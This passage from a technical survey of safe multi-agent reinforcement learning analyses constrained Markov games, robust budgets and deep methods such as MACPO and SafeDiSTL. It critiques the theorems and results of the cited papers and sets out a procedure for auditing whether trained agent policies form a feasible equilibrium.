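3. Inside S, let the agents update their task policies one after another. Each agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value, among the actions that keep the next state in S given what the others currently do.

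Every agent always has a choice in step 3, because its previous action still keeps the team in S. Since S never shrinks and the rewards within a fixed S never fall, the process converges. The result is a generalized Nash equilibrium in which no agent can raise the team's reward without leaving S. It guarantees safety at every step from every starting state in S, which an expected budget can't do. But the agents may miss rewards in states that the algorithm wrongly leaves out of S, as well as better joint policies that require two agents to change at once. The proof also assumes that the agents can evaluate their policies exactly and that transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, every possible next state would have to be safe, as at the AND nodes of McMahan's tree.

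Li and Azizan intend agents outside S to return to safety as fast as possible, but the safety value doesn't ensure this. Suppose one unsafe state with h = −1 leads back to S in the next step, and another with the same h never does. Both have a value of −γ_h, so agents choosing between them have no reason to pick the first.

### The neural version on simulated robots

For continuous states and actions, Li and Azizan approximate the scheme with neural networks in Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC). The agents can no longer list the safe actions, so each agent's objective includes the safety value, weighted by a multiplier. The multiplier responds to an average over sampled states, so the guarantee for every state no longer holds. By definition, the exact V_h is zero at every safe state, so a small error in the network can make a safe state look unsafe. No state has an exact value above zero,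 so with exact values the multipliers could never fall.

The tests use three simulated robots, with each robot's joints divided among two to four agents. The robots must run forward within limits on posture and speed. One robot, for example, must keep its torso within 0.3 radians of level and its speed at or below 2.5. Across six settings with five training runs each, MADAC got more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two methods built for expected budgets, with similar or fewer violations. On the four-legged robot, it got about as much reward as HASAC, a method without constraints, and violated the limits far less. MADAC still broke the speed limit heavily early in training, when it had learned to run fast but not yet to slow down. Li and Azizan don't test whether any single agent could still improve, so the experiments don't show that the agents reached an equilibrium.

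Later work offers stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions*, keep the agents within a shared constraint set throughout the search for an equilibrium. A control barrier function limits how fast the agents may approach the boundary of the set, so they can't cross it. The method converges to an exact generalized Nash equilibrium, even when each agent knows only its neighbours' decisions. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a safety theorem for each agent that requires smooth constraints and controls that can influence each constraint at its limit independently of the others. An agent with two controls can't meet this second condition when three constraints are at their limits.

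### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

A policy that meets its budget in a simulator may exceed it in reality. Suppose that when both agents in the two-agent game choose action 2, they incur the cost of 1 only with probability p. They estimate p at 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If they trust the estimate, they can choose x = y = 0.79 and earn 3.29. If p is really 1, their expected cost is then 0.625, which exceeds the budget of 1/2. To stay within the budget for every possible p, they have to return to x = y = 0.71 and earn 3.09.

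For single agents, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* states the general problem as maximising the worst-case reward while meeting the constraints in the worst case. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, introduce a version with several agents, where an adversary picks the transition probabilities. Their solution concept is the robust and feasible Nash equilibrium. In the notation used here, we can express the idea by letting 𝒫 be the set of possible transition rules and writing

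Rᵢ^worst(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of Rᵢ(π, P) and Cᵢ^worst(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of Cᵢ(π, P).

A profile is feasible if Cᵢ^worst(π) ≤ bᵢ for every agent, and it is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its worst-case reward by a deviation that satisfies its constraint.

The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* points out for single agents. Suppose a risky action succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Success gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, while failure and a safe alternative action both give zero reward and zero cost. The expected reward is lowest when the probability is 0.4, and the expected cost is highest when it is 0.6. With a cost budget of 0.3, the agent can take the risky action at most half the time, for a worst-case expected reward of 2.

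This makes multipliers unreliable even for one agent. A standard simplification combines reward and cost into r − λc and evaluates both under the same worst model. Dynamic programming can then solve the problem if the adversary picks the transitions separately in each state. Separate worst models for reward and cost are at least as bad for the agent as a common one, so the simplification gives an upper bound on the true optimum. In the example, the lowest such bound is 3, at λ = 10, although the agent can guarantee only 2. The risky and safe actions also tie at that multiplier, so it does not determine how often the agent may take the risk.

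Chang and colleagues also use a relaxation that gives an upper bound, because they regard computing an exact equilibrium as intractable. They use Kakutani's theorem to prove that the relaxed problem has an equilibrium, and give a decentralised algorithm that alternates between robust dynamic programming and multiplier updates. When the relaxation is tight, the algorithm recovers an exact robust and feasible equilibrium. Their experiment in a single grid world agrees with the theory.

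The value of this guarantee depends on how often the relaxation is tight. If 𝒫 contains only one model, the problem is an ordinary constrained Markov game, so the two-agent game on which a primal-dual method can alternate forever is a special case. Any guarantee of exact recovery has to exclude that game or rely on a solver that avoids the cycle. For single agents, *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs* drops the multipliers. Its method reduces the worst-case cost when the policy violates a constraint and otherwise raises the worst-case reward. It finds a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² iterations.

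Robustness makes games harder even without budgets. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) proves that finding a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player zero-sum matrix games with uncertain rewards, although a linear program solves such games when the rewards are known. *Online Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainties* (2025) shows that some games are hard to learn from experience because the worst model may lead to states that the agents never see in training. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, prove that stationary robust equilibria exist under an irreducibility condition. However, each agent plans for its own worst model, so two agents may plan for models that can't both be correct. They leave open the case where all agents share one worst model.

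A robust budget still limits only an average, while an anytime budget limits every run and also protects against some model errors. McMahan's tree depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are, so wrong probabilities can't put a run over budget as long as the model includes every outcome that can occur. Wrong probabilities can still lead to a policy that earns poor rewards.

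In some control problems, agents can have both kinds of protection. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (Patra, Jain and Hota, 2026) studies agents that steer linear systems under bounded disturbances and repeatedly plan a few steps ahead. The agents plan with tighter limits than the real ones to leave room for the disturbances. Every later planning problem remains feasible whatever disturbances occur, and the states converge to a neighbourhood of a variational equilibrium. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how far the disturbances can push the systems off course.

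## Training with neural networks and checking the result

Exact methods have to list every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joints and impractical for an inventory network with 400 products. In practice, each agent's policy is a neural network that turns observations into action probabilities, and training adjusts the network using sampled episodes. The convergence theorems in the earlier sections don't cover such networks, so after training we have to check whether the profile is feasible and whether any agent could still gain by deviating.

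### The first deep methods

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two methods that later researchers usually use as baselines. In the paper's setting, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. An agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action.

In the theoretical algorithm, the agents update their policies one after another in random order. Each agent tries to raise the shared reward, given the changes earlier agents have just made. It has to keep its own predicted cost within budget and stay close to its old policy in every state, where the slack in the other agents' budgets determines how close it must stay.

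Under the theorem, the reward never falls and every profile along the way meets all budgets, provided that the starting profile is feasible and the effect of each action on total reward and cost is known exactly. The permitted steps are tiny. For example, if γ = 0.99, a single action can change an agent's expected total cost by up to 1, and that agent has a slack of 1, then another agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability may shift that probability by less than 0.004.

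The theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, since agents that never changed their policies would also satisfy it. Its claim about budgets is false because it relies on a bound that leaves out the direct effect of other agents' policy changes. The bound adds the predicted effect of an agent's own policy change on its cost to a correction for how far all the policies have moved. Suppose agent 2 alone decides whether the team enters a state where agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's actions have no effect on its cost, so both terms are zero. The bound then implies that agent 1's cost can't rise, even if agent 2 switches from never entering the state to always entering it. Repairing the bound would require each agent to also predict its effect on the others' costs.

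The practical version of MACPO replaces the exact quantities with sampled estimates and linear approximations. If an update exceeds a cost budget, the agent takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead subtracts the costs, weighted by multipliers, from the reward. It then applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

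Gu and colleagues test MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots that must avoid unsafe areas, with different agents controlling different body parts. Over five training runs per task, both methods quickly bring the cost to almost zero, even from an unsafe start. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earns more reward than MACPO. HAPPO, which ignores the constraints, earns the highest reward on every task.

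Newer tests are less favourable. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) adds a shared message board where agents post when they predict danger. It compares methods by "feasible return", the best return of any saved version of a policy that kept its average cost within the budget. On tasks where robots must control their speed, Co2PO scores 1,709, MAPPO-Lagrangian 1,593 and MACPO 738. A good feasible return doesn't mean that the final policy is safe. Unconstrained MAPPO scores 866, but its final policies have an average cost of 525, compared with 1.5 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. On the navigation tasks, Patel and Truong report that no method met the budget during training.

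### Learning who bears a shared constraint

A common multiplier sets the total pressure to reduce a shared cost, but it doesn't have to fall on all agents equally. Cao and colleagues learn the division during training. With N agents, agent i trains on the reward

rᵢ − N λ ρᵢ c,

where the shares ρᵢ add up to 1. Equal shares give the usual penalty λc, and a larger share makes an agent care more about the cost. The multiplier λ still responds only to the total cost.

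To choose the shares, the algorithm makes several copies of the current networks and trains each copy for a few updates. It estimates how the shares affect the total reward after these updates, then adjusts the shares and discards the copies. The estimate includes the shares' indirect effect on the training data, since different shares lead to policies that collect different data. In the main experiment, this takes 16 trial updates for every 10 real ones.

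Unlike in most benchmarks, the agents have their own rewards. The tasks are energy use in buildings, inventory control, harvesting a common resource and driving:

| Task | Agents | Total reward, equal shares | Total reward, learned shares | Cost, learned shares | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.73 | 28.76 |
| Inventory | 400 | −596.3 million | −591.4 million | 21.30 million | 20.35 million |
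| Harvest | 7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving | 4 | 49.7 | 64.3 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the inventory task, the table gives only the first of two costs. That cost stays over budget, so the result isn't a constrained equilibrium. In the harvest task, about half the budget remains unused. At an equilibrium with unused budget, the multiplier would be zero and the shares would have no effect, so the gain must come from the course of training or from chance.

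The building costs are within budget only on average over three training runs. Their standard deviation is 7.48, so at least one run must have exceeded the budget by more than 4. The result is also sensitive to the settings. Cao and colleagues try six variations of the main setting, and all six exceed the budget on average. Three of them also earn less than equal shares do.

The building task also shows why reward and cost alone don't show whether policies form an equilibrium. Under equal shares, two of the three buildings, which carry 39.5% and 38.7% of the penalty under learned shares, cooled too much. In one matched episode, the first of these used 37.6 kWh less electricity with learned shares, and its comfort score improved by 4,430. Cooling less was in its own interest and reduced the shared load, so it very likely had a profitable feasible deviation under equal shares. If so, the learned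 shares corrected a poorly trained policy rather than moving the buildings from one equilibrium to another.

The theorem about selecting equilibria covers only convex games, and Cao and colleagues say that deep networks violate its conditions. The only evidence for the networks they train is measured reward and cost.

### Splitting a joint cost by influence

When three robots carry a load into an obstacle, none of them can learn from a team-wide penalty what to change. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost at each step among the agents according to how strongly each one's action influenced the violation.

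The cost of an episode is the depth of its worst violation, so it increases only when a violation becomes deeper than all earlier ones. A differentiable simulator calculates how much a small change in each action would have changed the safety margin of the whole episode, including delayed effects. Each agent's share of a cost increase is proportional to the size of this effect. The shares always add up to the team's cost, and the multiplier depends on that total rather than on the individual shares.

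Zheng and colleagues train six times per task, and all agents share the reward. When a team carries a load around one obstacle, it reaches the goal without a violation in 35.6% of episodes with their method, against 7.0% with MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0% with MACPO. With three obstacles, the rates are 3.5%, 2.2% and 0%. In a task where four agents must stay in communication range, the rate is 43.9%, against 32.8% with MAPPO-Lagrangian. In a traffic network, their method completes 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, MACPO 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42%. All three cause little or no overload in the centre.

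These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the cost, because the two constrained baselines also use a separate network for each agent, while the new method uses one network for all. A fairer comparison keeps the shared network and divides the cost equally. With one obstacle, the best such variant succeeds in only 5.6% of episodes, so how the cost is divided matters a great deal there. In the traffic task, equal division completes more trips than the new method (79%) with almost as little time over the limit (0.5% of MAPPO's, against 0.3% for the new method). The other design choices therefore contribute more to the traffic result.

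The method does not guarantee an equilibrium. It measures only the size of an agent's influence, so an agent that steers the load away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that steers the load towards it. Because the shares of blame change from step to step, each agent effectively trains against a different cost from the one in its constraint. Even if training converges, an agent may have a profitable feasible deviation.

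### Fairness as a shared constraint

Ekpo, Argawal and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium-Seeking Fairness in Multiagent Healthcare Automation*, use a constraint to spread work evenly. Three agents with a common reward carry out a simulated resuscitation. If wᵢ is the number of tasks that agent i completes, Jain's fairness index is

F(w) = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (n (w₁² + … + wₙ²)).

The index is 1 if all n agents do the same amount of work and 1/n if one agent does everything. The method, Fair-GNE, requires the index to reach a threshold τ and raises a multiplier when the index is below τ.

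The paper shows that a policy and multiplier that satisfy the standard optimality conditions form an equilibrium. With exact maximisation, this agrees with the earlier result about resting points of primal-dual methods. The paper also claims, incorrectly, that training converges to such a point when there are finitely many policies and each step maximises exactly. For example, suppose two agents earn 4 if one of them does all the work and 3 if they share it equally, and τ = 0.75. The index is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The multiplier rises to about 2, where the two arrangements tie, and the agents then alternate between them forever.

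At τ = 0.85, the average index is 0.89 and the team succeeds in 86% of episodes. The baselines with fixed penalties have an index of 0.33, the lowest possible for three agents, but two of these baselines succeed in about 95% of episodes. The results at looser thresholds are inconsistent. For τ = 0.75, Ekpo and colleagues report an average index of 0.44 but also say that 95% of episodes reach the threshold. If both figures described the same episodes, the average would be at least 0.71. The 95% figure may come from training and the 0.44 from the final evaluation, in which case the final policy violates the constraint.

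They also count how often the product of the multiplier and the remaining slack is close to zero, and treat a high rate as evidence of an equilibrium. This checks only one of the optimality conditions. In the two-agent game, the product is exactly zero at x = y = 0.6 with a multiplier of zero, but either agent can gain by deviating.

| Method | Rewards | Theoretical result | Evidence for trained networks |
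|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | shared | rising reward; the claim about budgets is false | reward and cost |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | shared | none for the practical updates | reward and cost |
| Learned shares | individual | equilibrium selection in convex games | reward and cost |
| SafeDiSTL | shared | shares add up to the total cost | reward, success and violations |
| Fair-GNE | shared | resting points are equilibria; the convergence claim is false | success, fairness and multipliers |

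Most of these benchmarks are fully cooperative. When agents share a reward and constraints, the best feasible profile is an equilibrium, so increasing the reward while staying feasible at least brings it closer to the reward of that equilibrium. When rewards differ, an agent may still gain by changing its policy even if the total reward is high.

### How to audit a trained profile

An audit treats the trained networks as a candidate equilibrium and doesn't depend on how they were trained. It has five steps:

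1. Fix the profile exactly as the agents will use it, including its randomness, memory and messages.
2. Estimate each cost from new episodes, with a confidence interval.
3. For each agent, freeze the other agents' policies and search for the best policy that meets that agent's own budgets.
4. Estimate the reward and cost of each deviation from another set of new episodes.
5. Report the largest gain as ε, together with the cost intervals.

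The first step matters because many researchers evaluate a simplified policy. Patel and Truong, for example, remove the randomness during evaluation. Doing this at the best equilibrium of the two-agent game, x = y = 0.71, makes both agents always choose action 2, which raises the cost from 1/2 to 1.

For the second step, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that requires only independent episodes and a known range. If the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and B, the average over n episodes is within t of the true expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ when

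n ≥ B² ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

With six steps that each cost at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 36 × 3.69 / 0.02, or about 6,640 episodes. With only 50 episodes, the tolerance would be 1.15. A smaller range requires far fewer episodes. For example, if an episode can cost at most 1 in total, 185 are enough for a tolerance of 0.1. If ten costs must all lie within their intervals at once, we replace δ with δ/10, which raises the number of episodes from 6,640 to about 10,800.

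A profile that uses its whole budget can't pass a strict test, because the confidence interval always extends above the budget. The agents can train with a slightly smaller budget to leave room for sampling error. If the limit has to hold on every run, checking the average isn't enough. If n independent episodes contain no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a violation in an episode is below about 3/n.

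In the third step, freezing the other agents turns the game into a CMDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen, but not while they are still learning. The state of this CMDP must include anything the frozen policies remember. If the deviating agent normally sees only part of the state, we can let it see everything during the search. This can only increase its best gain, so finding a small gain under full information suggests that the gain under partial information is also small.

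A linear program finds the best deviation exactly in a small game, but in a large one we have to train another network to find it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test for games without constraints. A network trained to exploit known Nash strategies gains almost nothing, as it should. But a network that had learned nothing would also pass this test, so we should also run the search on a profile with a known profitable deviation and check that it finds the gain.

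A deviation found by training gives only a lower bound on the best gain. For any λ ≥ 0, the dual function D(λ) of the deviating agent's CMDP gives an upper bound on what the agent can earn. This bound is valid only if we solve the MDP with the penalised reward exactly or overestimate its value. If the two bounds are close, we know ε fairly precisely.

### The audit on the two-agent game

Suppose training ends at x = y = 0.6, the profile that passed the deterministic test earlier. It earns 2.88 at a cost of 0.36, so it is feasible with a slack of 0.14.

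With agent 2 frozen at y = 0.6, agent 1's reward is 2.4 + 0.8x and its cost is 0.6x. Its best feasible deviation is therefore x = 0.833, which uses the whole budget and earns 3.07. The upper bound with λ = 4/3 is also 3.07, so no feasible deviation is better. By symmetry, agent 2 can gain the same amount, so ε is 3.07 − 2.88, or about 0.19.

The usual measure of deviation gains ignores the budget. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes each agent's gain from its best deviation of any kind and averages these gains over the agents. Here are both kinds of gain for four profiles:

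| Profile (x, y) | Reward | Cost | Largest gain ignoring the budget | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 2.88 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 3.09 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the audit leaves out the budget, the best equilibrium looks slightly worse than (0.6, 0.6), even though no agent can gain by a feasible deviation at that equilibrium. The audit should also report the largest gain rather than the average. With 400 agents, an average gain of 0.01 could mean that one agent gains 4 and the rest gain nothing.

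An audit can also improve the profile, because adopting a deviation it finds is a step of coordinate ascent. Here, adopting agent 1's deviation moves the profile to (0.833, 0.6), which lies on the curve of equilibria.

### Signs of failure

Oscillating multipliers are often visible before the audit starts. As in the earlier primal-dual run, the policy may jump from one side of the budget to the other whenever the multiplier passes a critical value. We should plot the multipliers and the cost of each saved policy without smoothing, because a moving average can hide the jumps. A multiplier that stays near its cap is also a warning. In the fairness experiment with τ = 0.85, the multiplier averaged 19.0 with a cap of 20, so the penalty may have been too weak to enforce the threshold reliably.

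A profile may also be feasible only on average, because slack in one training round, training run or group of starting states can offset violations in another. The audit therefore has to cover each trained profile that someone intends to use, not the average over several training runs or an unidentified best profile from some point during training.

Some agents may have no feasible response to the others' policies. To test this, we hold those policies fixed and minimise the agent's cost, ignoring its reward. If the minimum exceeds the budget, the agent can't meet its constraint by changing only its own policy. Without this test, we would find no feasible deviation and wrongly report a gain of zero. At a feasible profile, every agent has at least one feasible response, its current policy, but with playerwise constraints another agent's deviation can leave it with none. We should therefore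 repeat the test after each deviation found in the third step.

Finally, the agents may have reached an equilibrium with a low reward, such as (0, 0) in the two-agent game. We can't detect this from ε, but we can restart training from different profiles and compare the results. When all agents have the same reward and share the constraints, we can also compute the most a single controller could earn within the budget, which is 3.5 in this game. If the agents earn much less than that, they may be able to improve, although independent agents can't always reach the controller's reward.

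### What the audit misses

The audit tests one agent at a time, so it misses profitable deviations by several agents together, such as the move from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). We could treat each pair of agents as one controller and solve its CMDP with the others frozen. But 400 agents form 79,800 pairs, and far more groups of three or more.

It also assumes that every agent continues to satisfy its constraint. The audit should therefore separately report the gain an agent could get by ignoring its budget, because any fine or other enforcement has to outweigh that gain. At (0, 0), the gain is zero, so the agents would stay there even without enforcement.

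The result holds only for the policies we froze. If the agents continue to learn, a deviation by one agent changes what the others do next, and that agent's eventual gain may be larger or smaller than ε. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, so running 6,640 simulated episodes does not protect against errors in the simulator.
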